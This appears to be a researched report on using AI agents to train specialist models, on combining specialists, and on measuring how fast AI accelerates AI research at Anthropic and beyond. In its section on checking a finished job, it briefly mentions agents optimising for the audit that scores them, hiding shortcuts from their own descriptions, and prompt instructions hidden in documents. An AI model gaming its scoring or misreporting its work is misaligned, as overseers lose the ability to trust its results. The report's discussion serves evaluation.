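Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to AI training a leading model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the measured safety gap with roughly 2,400 training examples. Anthropic's full safety training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. But the agent was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, while the full training also had to address problems outside those ten behaviours.

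### Checking a finished job

Suppose an agent returns a model that finds renewal dates in leases and reports that it is 90% accurate. These checks would show whether to believe it:

1. Test the model on leases that the agent could neither see nor use for scoring. TrainExplorer picks its final model by its score on the benchmark, which favours lucky versions. If ten equally good models are each 80% accurate and each takes a separate test of 100 questions, the best will score about 86% on average. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), which tests agents on models that handle images, sound and video, avoids this by keeping separate questions for development and for the final score. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRAGBench*, had agents build document search systems and found that larger gains in development did not always bring higher scores on hidden questions.

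2. Trace every training example to its source and confirm which model the agent started from. The search for test material has to include reworded copies, because a simple text match would miss a lease with the names changed. Someone should also read the code, since the agent's own description may leave out a shortcut.

3. Repeat the whole job from the beginning, preferably at least three times. GPT-5.2 averaged 52.5% on function calling, with a standard deviation of 40.8 points. One good model may be all a customer needs, provided it passes a fresh test, but a developer who plans to run thousands of jobs needs to know how often they fail.

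4. Give the untrained model the same test. If 85% of the leases renew on the same date, a model that always gives that date is already 85% accurate, and the agent has added only five points.

5. Try a good prompt without any training. The developer should test the base model with several worked examples and also a current generalist with clear instructions. If either does as well as the specialist, training is worthwhile only if it makes the system cheaper, faster or more private to run.

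6. Test the abilities that the score leaves out. The lease model should recognise when a lease has no renewal date, and it should ignore instructions hidden in a document. An agent that earns its score only from leases with dates has no reason to preserve either ability.

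## Combining many specialists into one system

Suppose a company has 50 specialist models. One finds renewal dates in leases, another checks invoices, and each is 90% reliable at its own task. Together they cover 50 tasks, but only for someone who knows which model to use. Adding a 51st expands what they cover only if none of the others already does its task well enough. Even a large collection may be unable to do a job that combines several tasks. To decide whether the company can afford to renew a lease, for example, someone has to get the renewal terms from one model and the budget from another, then consider them together.

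A developer can keep the specialists separate and route each task to the right one, attach them to one base model as adapters, merge their weights, or train a single generalist to imitate them all.

### Routing tasks to specialists

A router sends each request to the model it predicts will handle it best. A coordinating agent divides a job into steps, sends each step to a specialist and assembles the results.

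Suppose the router picks the right specialist 95% of the time and every misrouted task fails. The chance that one step succeeds is then about 86%:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

If a job has five steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, the chance of completing it is:

0.855⁵ ≈ 0.46

Perfect routing would raise the job's success rate only to 59%, because the specialists' own errors also accumulate across steps. Sending misrouted tasks to a generalist that can do 60% of them would instead raise the rate to 54%. Checking each step helps more. If a checker caught every failure and a second attempt were as likely to succeed as the first, the job would succeed 90% of the time. But a second attempt often fails for the same reason as the first, so the real gain would be smaller.

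Routers have done rather badly in tests on general-purpose models. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods, using 33 models and 21 datasets. Several of the methods, including the commercial router OpenRouter, did not reliably beat the best single model. In the part of the test that used 20 small models, the best single model averaged 68.0 and the best router 71.9, while a perfect choice of model for every question would have averaged 91.6 (*Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, 2026).

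Some of that last gap is probably luck. If 20 models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, but no router could predict which one. Routers also miss real differences between models. On questions that at most three of the 20 models got right, two of the better routers chose a model that answered correctly only about 24% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice.

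*The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that 21 routing methods all levelled off at about the same accuracy. More training data, larger networks for processing the question and further tuning added only 1.24 points on average. The wording of a question often doesn't show which model will fail on it, so a router might do better if it could use the models' first attempts.

Recognising the kind of task is much easier. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Lee (2026) had 14 models answer 294 questions twice, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model got 245 right for $7.69 per run. A fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of task type and language got 262 right for $3.33. Lee chose the table using the same questions, which makes its score higher than it would be on new ones. Also, 5.4% of individual scores changed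 between two identical runs.

This is encouraging for specialist models, because choosing between a lease reader and an invoice checker mostly requires recognising the task. But benchmark tasks are already labelled by type. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) points out that a router in a real product has to infer the type from what users write.

### Swapping adapters on one base model

Fifty separate models also take a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes, so 50 of them need 700. Adapters avoid most of this. If *W* is one of the base model's weight matrices, the adapted model uses:

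W + AB

*A* and *B* are long, thin matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *A* has eight columns and *B* has eight rows, they contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. In *Zhyper*, Abdalla, Frey and colleagues (2025) trained adapters with about 3.4 million weights each for a 7-billion-weight model. Fifty of these adapters take up about 340 megabytes, so they and the base model fit in less than 15 gigabytes.

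The system still needs a router to pick the adapter, and a wrong choice can ruin the answer. The adapters also depend on one base model, because each is a correction to that model's weights. When a better base model appears, the developer has to train all 50 again. At less than $60 each, the price of the agent-run jobs in PostTrainBench, retraining them would cost under $3,000, plus testing.

Storage becomes a problem again if a system turns every new document into an adapter. At the size above, a million documents would need almost 7 terabytes. *Latent Merger* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines the documents' internal representations first and then generates one adapter of fixed size. This worked better than merging the finished adapters.

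### Generating an adapter from a description

In *Text-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025) try to remove the training job altogether. Their system is a hypernetwork, a network that produces another network's weights. It takes a written description of a task and, in a single step, outputs the weights of a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, the standard kind described above.

*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the team at Sakana AI trained the hypernetwork. The team used 479 tasks, each with a description and 128 examples. One program turned each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the hypernetwork turned those numbers into an adapter for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Training adjusted only the hypernetwork, to bring the adapted model's answers closer to the correct ones.

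The team tested the system on ten benchmarks it had not been trained on. Eight of them also allowed a comparison with adapters trained in the usual way.

| Method | Average on ten benchmarks | Average on eight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.8% | 60.0% |
| Task description in the prompt | 60.6% | – |
| One adapter trained on all 479 tasks | 66.3% | 71.9% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 67.7% | 73.9% |
| A separate adapter trained for each benchmark | – | 75.8% |

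On the eight benchmarks, Text-to-LoRA achieved 88% of the gain from separately trained adapters, but a single adapter that ignored the description achieved 75%. When Abdalla and colleagues repeated the comparison, Text-to-LoRA scored 66.4% and the single adapter 65.4%, a statistically insignificant difference. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from general practice at answering such questions.

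Text-to-LoRA also did much worse on some tasks than the averages suggest. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, it scored 64.9% in the same repeat, while a trained adapter scored 87.9%. Charakorn and colleagues found that mismatched descriptions produced worse adapters, so the description does have some effect. They also found that training on more tasks improved results on new ones. *vSFT* (2026) describes later systems that generate adapters from code repositories and written skills.

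### Merging weights

Merging turns several specialists into one model without further training. It requires specialists with the same architecture, and in practice they should all come from the same base model. The simplest method averages their weights, but if ten specialists have each changed different weights, averaging leaves only a tenth of each change. Task arithmetic adds the changes together instead:

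merged weights = θ₀ + c₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + c₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + ...

Here θ₀ stands for the base model's weights, θ₁ and θ₂ for those of two specialists, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ for how much of each specialist's change to keep. The changes can still conflict. Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, contract training raises it to 1.4, and medical training lowers it to 0.8. Keeping both changes in full gives 1.2, which suits neither task. The TIES method discards the smallest changes and chooses one direction for each weight where the changes conflict, before adding the rest.

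Researchers compare methods by measuring what share of the specialists' gain over the starting model the combined model keeps. This is similar to measuring the share of the gap that agents closed in PostTrainBench.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) merged specialists in mathematics, following instructions and software engineering. Averaging kept 33% of the gain, and task arithmetic kept 86%. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) got better results by tuning the merge carefully. Merged models with 8 billion weights kept 99% of the gain, and those with 1.7 billion kept 87%. Merging also worked better when the specialists' skills were less alike. Computing a merge takes minutes on an ordinary processor, but choosing the best one requires running each candidate on test questions.

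Merging works much less well after heavy training. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined six specialists built at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. Each had gone through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which moved it far from their shared starting model. The best merge kept only 42% of the specialists' gain. It was slightly worse than the starting model at general reasoning and at business tasks that involve using tools.

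### Distilling specialists into one generalist

DeepSeek used distillation to combine its specialists for *DeepSeek-V3.2*. It trained a specialist from the same pretrained model for each of six domains: mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agent tasks, agent coding and agent search. It also covered writing and general question answering. Each specialist was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and then generated training examples in its own field. DeepSeek trained the final model on these examples and reports that models trained this way scored "only marginally below" the specialists. Further reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, including the environments its agents had built, effectively closed the gap.

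A weakness of this recipe is that the student learns only from text the specialists wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes. If it misreads a clause in the first line of an answer, its training may not have included an example of how to recover.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the answers during training. Software sends each answer to the specialist for that subject. The specialist doesn't write an answer of its own. At every point in the student's answer, it calculates how probable each possible next token is, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. If *p* is the student's probability for a token and *q* the specialist's, training reduces this sum over the possible tokens:

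Σ p log(p/q)

Suppose the student has reached the notice period in a contract and gives "30" a probability of 60% and "60" a probability of 40%, while the specialist gives them 10% and 90%. The sum is 0.75. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the sum falls to 0.04. The student gets a correction like this at every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole answer.

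Several companies adopted the method in 2026. DeepSeek used it in place of the mixed reinforcement learning stage for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with more than ten specialists. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists, each with 250 billion weights. They don't all fit on the processors at once, so software keeps one loaded and swaps in the others as needed. Only one specialist scores each answer, so adding specialists doesn't increase the amount of scoring. NVIDIA still needed 128 large server nodes for this stage of *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

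The combined model can come very close to its teachers' performance. Ma and colleagues used the method on MiMo-V2-Flash, a Xiaomi model with 309 billion weights. The combined model beat the relevant specialist on five of seven benchmarks, and its scores ranged from 2.2 points below the specialist's to 1.8 points above.

Researchers disagree about whether the extra complexity is worthwhile. The table shows the share of the specialists' gain that each method kept in three experiments. The first column comes from Ma and colleagues' smaller experiment, the second from Xie and colleagues, and the third from Liang and colleagues.

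| Method | Three skills, 30 billion weights | Three skills, 8 billion weights | Six heavily trained specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging weights | 33% | – | 24% |
| Best merge | 86% | 99% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 82% | 98% | 11% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 94% | 98% | 30% |
| Reinforcement learning on all skills together | 88% | 102% | – |

Xie and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons made fine-tuning look worse than it is. When they tuned each method separately and kept only the specialists' successful answers, on-policy distillation lost its advantage. It also used 15 to 23 times as much GPU time as fine-tuning. On one set of skills, it took 383 GPU-hours, compared with 26 for fine-tuning.

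Their case is strong for specialists that have stayed close to the starting model, but the Kuaishou results suggest it doesn't hold for all specialists. Even there, 11% may be too low for fine-tuning, because Liang and colleagues trained every method with the same learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each adjustment. Xie and colleagues had found that fine-tuning works best at about five times the rate that on-policy distillation needs.

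Liang and colleagues raised the share to 97% by changing the training procedure. They started the student from an average of all the models and chose questions that a specialist could answer but the original student could not. They gave every specialist equal influence, because those with long answers would otherwise dominate the training. They also used a frozen copy of the averaged model as an extra teacher to keep the student from drifting too far. Removing either the equal weighting or the extra teacher lowered the result by about 30 percentage points. A short second stage improved the one skill that still lagged. The whole process took 585 GPU-hours, or about $1,500 at $2.50 an hour, not counting the cost of making the specialists.

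A good average can hide a large loss in one skill. *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026) describes students that started from a merged model and were then trained in four subjects with ordinary on-policy distillation. The student with 4 billion weights kept only 47% of the gain in medicine, and the one with 1.7 billion kept 32%. The smaller student had kept 44% after the merge alone, so distillation made it worse at medicine. Teaching one subject after another is also risky. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites an experiment in which a student taught by three specialists in turn forgot much of what it had learned earlier, unless the specialists approached problems in similar ways.

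### Whether specialists are necessary

A developer can sometimes build a good generalist without first training separate specialists. Across four models and two sets of skills, Xie and colleagues (last row of the table) trained one model on everything at once and kept 92% to 104% of the specialists' gain. Separate specialists are still convenient, because teams can work in parallel and a failed experiment in mathematics doesn't disturb the programming team.

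The case for small specialists is stronger when they are the finished product. *Exstill* (2026), which presents a chip for running such models, cites an estimate that a model with 7 billion weights is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. The same researchers estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three agent systems make to large models. *Exstill* also reports that a model with 8 billion weights, trained to choose among more than 10,000 software tools, outperformed one with 402 billion. The chip's designers have an interest in this conclusion, but Onit's contract reader also supports it, since it slightly outscored much larger generalists and cost far less to run.

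*Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that small tuned models rival GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at relation extraction, the task of finding facts in a text such as who works for whom. The large models received instructions but no worked examples, so the comparison favours the small ones.

Private knowledge can matter more than specialisation. On Kuaishou's own tests of reasoning about its field, the public model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 39.4 and the company's specialist scored 69.6. Most of this 30-point lead came from extra pretraining that all six specialists shared, which raised the score to 64.5. The specialist's own training added the other 5 points. A company with useful private data may therefore get most of the benefit from one adapted generalist.

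Generalist models have also taken over tasks from small models. Chat systems often use a separate small model to title conversations or decide whether to search the web. *DeepSeek-V4* describes having the main model do these tasks instead. The main model has already processed the conversation and can reuse that computation, whereas a small model would have to process it all again. DeepSeek also no longer has to maintain the extra model.

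Falling prices for generalist models also make specialists harder to justify. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* describes budget generalists that match the previous quarter's best model on most professional work, at 20% of the price per token. Suppose a specialist costs $20,000 to build and test and $1 to run on a thousand documents, while a generalist costs $10 for the same work. The specialist pays for itself after about 2.2 million documents. If an equally good generalist then appears at $2, a new specialist would need 20 million to break even. A developer could also rebuild the specialist on a cheaper base model, but a company with a few thousand documents is better off using the generalist.

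### Measuring scope

To measure scope, a developer needs a fixed list of tasks, a fixed standard and a limit on cost. If *sᵢ* is the system's success rate on task *i* and the standard is 90%, then:

scope = number of tasks with sᵢ ≥ 0.90

An average score is a poor substitute for counting the tasks a system passes. Suppose a system scores 95% on each of 40 tasks and 70% on each of another 60, for an average of 80%. Raising the weaker scores to 85% lifts the average to 89%, but if 85% is below the pass mark, the system still passes only 40 tasks.

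The test has to cover the whole system and use requests written as real users would write them. In the routing example, each of the 50 specialists meets a 90% standard alone, but with the router each one's success rate is 85.5%, so none of the tasks passes. Because a small change in success rate can change the number of passing tasks so much, it makes sense to report that number at several standards, such as 80%, 90% and 95%. Each task also needs enough questions. With 100 questions, a success rate of 90% has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so some tasks will pass or fail by chance. The developer should use one set of questions to choose the model for each task and another to count how many tasks pass.

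The list should include tasks the system wasn't trained to do, because combining skills can damage other abilities. Xie and colleagues trained small students to imitate larger specialists in three kinds of agent work. Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers kept 99% of the gain on those tasks, but scores on other tasks fell by an average of 14.8 points. On-policy distillation kept only 73% of the gain, but the other scores fell by only 3.3 points. Keeping the specialists separate avoids this loss as long as the original generalist remains available for everything else.

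Suppose a list has 50 tasks used in training and 150 others. Before training, the system passes 5 of the 50 and 60 of the 150. After training, it passes 48 of the 50 and 50 of the 150. Its scope has risen from 65 tasks to 98, an increase of about half, but a test of only the trained tasks would show a nearly tenfold increase.

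## How much faster AI development goes, and what limits it

The methods that produce specialist models also help produce the next general-purpose model, which can then help build its successor. If each model does this work better than the one before, development could speed up with every round. The size of this effect is hard to measure because a company that builds better models in less time has usually also bought more chips and hired more people.

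### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure the speedup is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

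The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR placed unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025. Scores rose about 15 points a year before that date and about 29 after it, according to 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

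The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. The index also needs an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the tests. When METR varied that assumption, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The ratio also depends on the baseline. Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before October 2025, and if its normal pace was 18 points a year, the ratio falls to 1.6.

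With models from all developers in the calculation, the ratio is only 1.4. METR says the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If the earlier figures were too low, 1.9 overstates the speed-up.

A single large jump can also look like a faster trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong fitted the same scores with one jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a jump with no change of pace could explain the public models alone, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

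Overall, METR judged that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and its team was not unanimous. All the published variants of the estimate are above 1, so Anthropic has very probably sped up, but nobody outside the company can say precisely by how much.

The cause of the acceleration is less clear. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7 times (80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72). Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

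Readers can't check METR's 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a believable reason.

AECI also measures speed much better than scope. It rises when models do better on well-specified tasks, most of which have clear answers. A model could gain 29 points by improving at mathematics and programming without reaching a 90% standard in any new occupation. METR is unsure how far the scores reflect broader abilities.

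### Code counts and staff surveys

Measures of individual work give much larger numbers. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. In March 2026, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, informal Slack polls, which staff answered with emoji reactions, gave an average of about 12 times for the best internal model. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence.

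METR (2026) also surveyed people, who estimated that AI tools had made them 3 times as fast but had increased the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, 2026 against 2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their output, March 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their speed, October 2026 | 12 |
| METR survey, speed of work | 3 |
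| METR survey, value of work | 1.4–2 |
| Growth of AECI scores at Anthropic | 1.9 |

Speedups can overstate the value of AI's work because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Presumably nobody would have spent that long on it, so the work was worth less than four years of a person's time. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in its March poll by asking only about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

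Self-reports have other weaknesses. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's previous research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

Code counts don't depend on anyone's impressions, but turning them into productivity takes a model. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree. One common model shows what the argument depends on. Let *s* be the share of working time that goes on code, and suppose that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Then:

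gain in output = (gain in code)^s

If a third of the time goes on code, 8 times as much code gives 8^(1/3), or 2, times the output. If Claude's code is more long-winded and each line is worth only half as much, the gain falls to 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the value of a line of code, which Anthropic warns about.

### Why the whole speeds up less than its parts

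Staff could be 12 times as fast at their desks while the company's models improve only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes a share *a* of the work *k* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before. The same arithmetic that limited the gain from a faster kernel then gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − a) + a/k]

If AI makes 90% of the work ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 5.3 times. Even if that 90% took no time, the remaining 10% would limit the overall speedup to ten times.

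| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up 90% of the work tenfold, extending that speed-up to 99% of the work saves as much time as making the original 90% a hundred times as fast. Once AI is quick at most of the work, a company gains more from automating another step than from a quicker model. This is also why the human checks described in earlier sections matter so much, even if they take little of the time today.

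The formula treats research as a fixed list of steps, but people change what they do when some steps become cheap. According to Brinsa, one Anthropic researcher told METR that some experiments were once not worth the day or two of programming they needed, and that with AI's help staff now try far more ideas. More ideas need more computing power to test, so a second common model makes progress depend on research labour *L* and experiment compute *C* together:

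pace of progress ∝ √(L × C)

If compute stays the same, doubling the pace of AI development takes four times the labour, and ten times the labour makes it only 3.2 times as fast. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a version of the formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that gives labour slightly more weight, *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45. In that version, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times the labour.

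These models assume that labour can always make up for missing compute to some extent. That is partly true, since researchers with few chips can plan more carefully, stop bad runs early and test ideas on smaller models. But the pace may instead depend on the harmonic mean of labour and compute, 2/(1/*L* + 1/*C*). If both start at 1, even unlimited labour can then only double the pace with compute fixed. The two formulas give very different estimates of what a million AI researchers could do with today's chips. Past data can't show which is closer to the truth, because no company has ever had that much labour and so little compute.

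### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this kind of model to infer that if AI has doubled the pace of AI development at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see its redacted evidence.

The argument starts with the two sources of better models, training compute and better algorithms. A better algorithm acts as a multiplier on compute, because it gets the same result from fewer calculations. Suppose each source used to provide half the progress. If compute goes on growing as before, it still provides 0.5 of the old pace, so a total of 2 requires 1.5 from algorithms, three times what they gave before. More generally, if algorithms used to provide a share *a*, they must now improve faster by a factor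 of:

1 + 1/a

If the share is two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally for improving algorithms, so the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in pace. Making progress 2 to 3 times as fast would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

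Ideas also get harder to find. Suppose that labour and experiment compute both had to double every year to maintain the old pace. At twice that pace, the combined effort must quadruple every year. If compute only doubles, labour has to grow eightfold, since √(8 × 2) = 4. Hiring doubles labour each year, so AI's contribution has to quadruple each year. If that contribution started at 4 times, it would need to reach 10 times after about eight months. Cotra's figure for today is "maybe" 10 times, which she calls very uncertain.

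Cotra compares having ten times the labour to every researcher living through ten days for each day outside. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses nearly the same definition. A fourfold gain would leave Anthropic indifferent between its AI tools and having technical staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had produced even a fourfold gain.

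Cotra points out that 10 is close to the 12 that staff reported in October. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the self-reports are weak evidence and the calculation is very sensitive to its starting point. If the true pace is 1.4 times the old one and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI alone gives a pace of 1.32 times the old one. If algorithms used to provide half the progress, they must improve 1.64 times as fast. Before ideas get any harder to find, that takes 2.7 times the labour, which is a large gain but far below 10.

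In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute. If algorithms provided 90% of past progress, they would need to improve only 2.1 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Squaring that, as Cotra does, would give about 4.5 times the labour instead of 9. Kaplan's account makes progress through software alone look more feasible, but it also makes the implied productivity of Anthropic's staff less extreme.

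Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up is due to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company with faster researchers has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute both double, the pace doubles, whereas doubling it through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. In Greenblatt's version of the model, labour would then account for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for extra compute brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%.

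Tadepalli's distinction is useful for predicting what comes next, because a company can start another thousand copies of a model in minutes if it has the chips to run them, but it can't add chips that quickly. A defender of METR's figure could still argue that AI triggered the whole increase, since the company gave researchers the extra compute only because AI had supplied more ideas worth testing.

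### When ideas get harder to find

A faster pace won't last if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If *r* is 2, each new doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, times as much research as the last.

Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the workforce doubles with every doubling of efficiency. The time for each doubling, compared with the previous one, is then:

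2^(1/r) / 2

This is less than 1 whenever *r* is greater than 1. Each improvement then pays for a quicker next one, and progress accelerates without extra chips or people. If the initial doubling takes a year, the following ones take:

| *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

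With *r* at 2, the formula predicts infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That is impossible, and some other limit would slow progress well before then. But a handful of doublings would be enough to change the world, so the formula doesn't need to hold for long.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* tries to find out which row applies. It compares how fast AI software has improved, in several areas of machine learning and computer science, with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software has probably improved faster, so *r* is probably above 1. Forethought concludes that an AI able to do all AI research could lead to far more capable systems within months, even if computing power stayed fixed.

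Counting researchers is a weak measure of effort because their computing power was growing too. Suppose efficiency rose fourfold while the number of researchers doubled. If effort is measured by researchers alone, *r* is 2. If experiment compute also rose fourfold and matters as much as labour, total effort rose by a factor of √(2 × 4), or 1.5 doublings, and *r* is 1.33. When AI later doubles the labour and the chips stay fixed, effort rises by only half a doubling. That raises efficiency by two thirds of a doubling, so the process slows down.

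Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute that experiments need. If doubling efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, both inputs double, and an *r* of 1.33 is enough for the process to speed up again. The dispute is therefore about whether useful experiments need less compute as models become more efficient. Tests of a small training trick probably do, but tests of how a method behaves at the scale of the largest current models may not, because that scale has kept growing.

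Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham took up the same question in July 2026 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, one of METR's *Notes*. It summarizes a new paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. Treating this as a question of degree seems right. AI can give research a large one-off boost even if *r* is well below 1, so a large boost doesn't prove that the process can sustain itself.

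The condition also applies fully only once people are no longer needed. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, development can go at most ten times faster, whatever the value of *r*. *r* may also not stay at its past value, since researchers may use up the easy ideas in one approach before they find another.

### Chips, judgement and waiting

Kaplan credits most recent progress to algorithms, but he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need a great deal of compute to discover which algorithms work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that chip production, power grid expansion or the speed of connections between chips might turn out to be the real limit, though it doesn't think a stall is likely.

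Training time is a separate limit. If a new generation of models takes three months to train, a company can produce only four generations a year, even if everything else happens instantly. Forethought thinks more efficient training could shorten the runs over time, but companies have an incentive to use each gain in efficiency to train a bigger model in the same time. Between generations, they can still improve a model with better post-training or better software around it.

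Research judgement would matter less if computing power were unlimited. Suppose one in ten of an experienced researcher's ideas works, compared with one in twenty of an AI system's. The AI then needs twice as many experiments to make the same progress. That hardly matters if there are spare chips, but if chips are the limit, the AI makes progress half as fast, and adding more AI researchers with the same judgement doesn't help.

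According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life". Similarly, agents in Epoch AI's InnovationEval failed to match a recently published training method. Anthropic replies that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also argues that development would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because people could spend nearly all their time choosing directions. If choosing directions is 5% of the work, that could make research up to 20 times as fast. Any further speedup would require people to choose faster or AI to take over some of the choosing.

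Some limits are about information, and companies can ease them. They can avoid model collapse by keeping their real data, and they can pay for more checking, although it can cost more than the work it checks. They can't speed up physical work in the same way. If a project needs nine months of computer work followed by a three-month factory trial, it would still take three months even if AI made the computer work instant, so it can go at most four times as fast.

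This affects the range of occupations AI can automate more than it affects AI research, because most experiments on models run on computers and return a score. As Reed argued, AI research might therefore progress very fast while many occupations remain almost as hard to automate as before.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding too.

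### Forecasts of full automation

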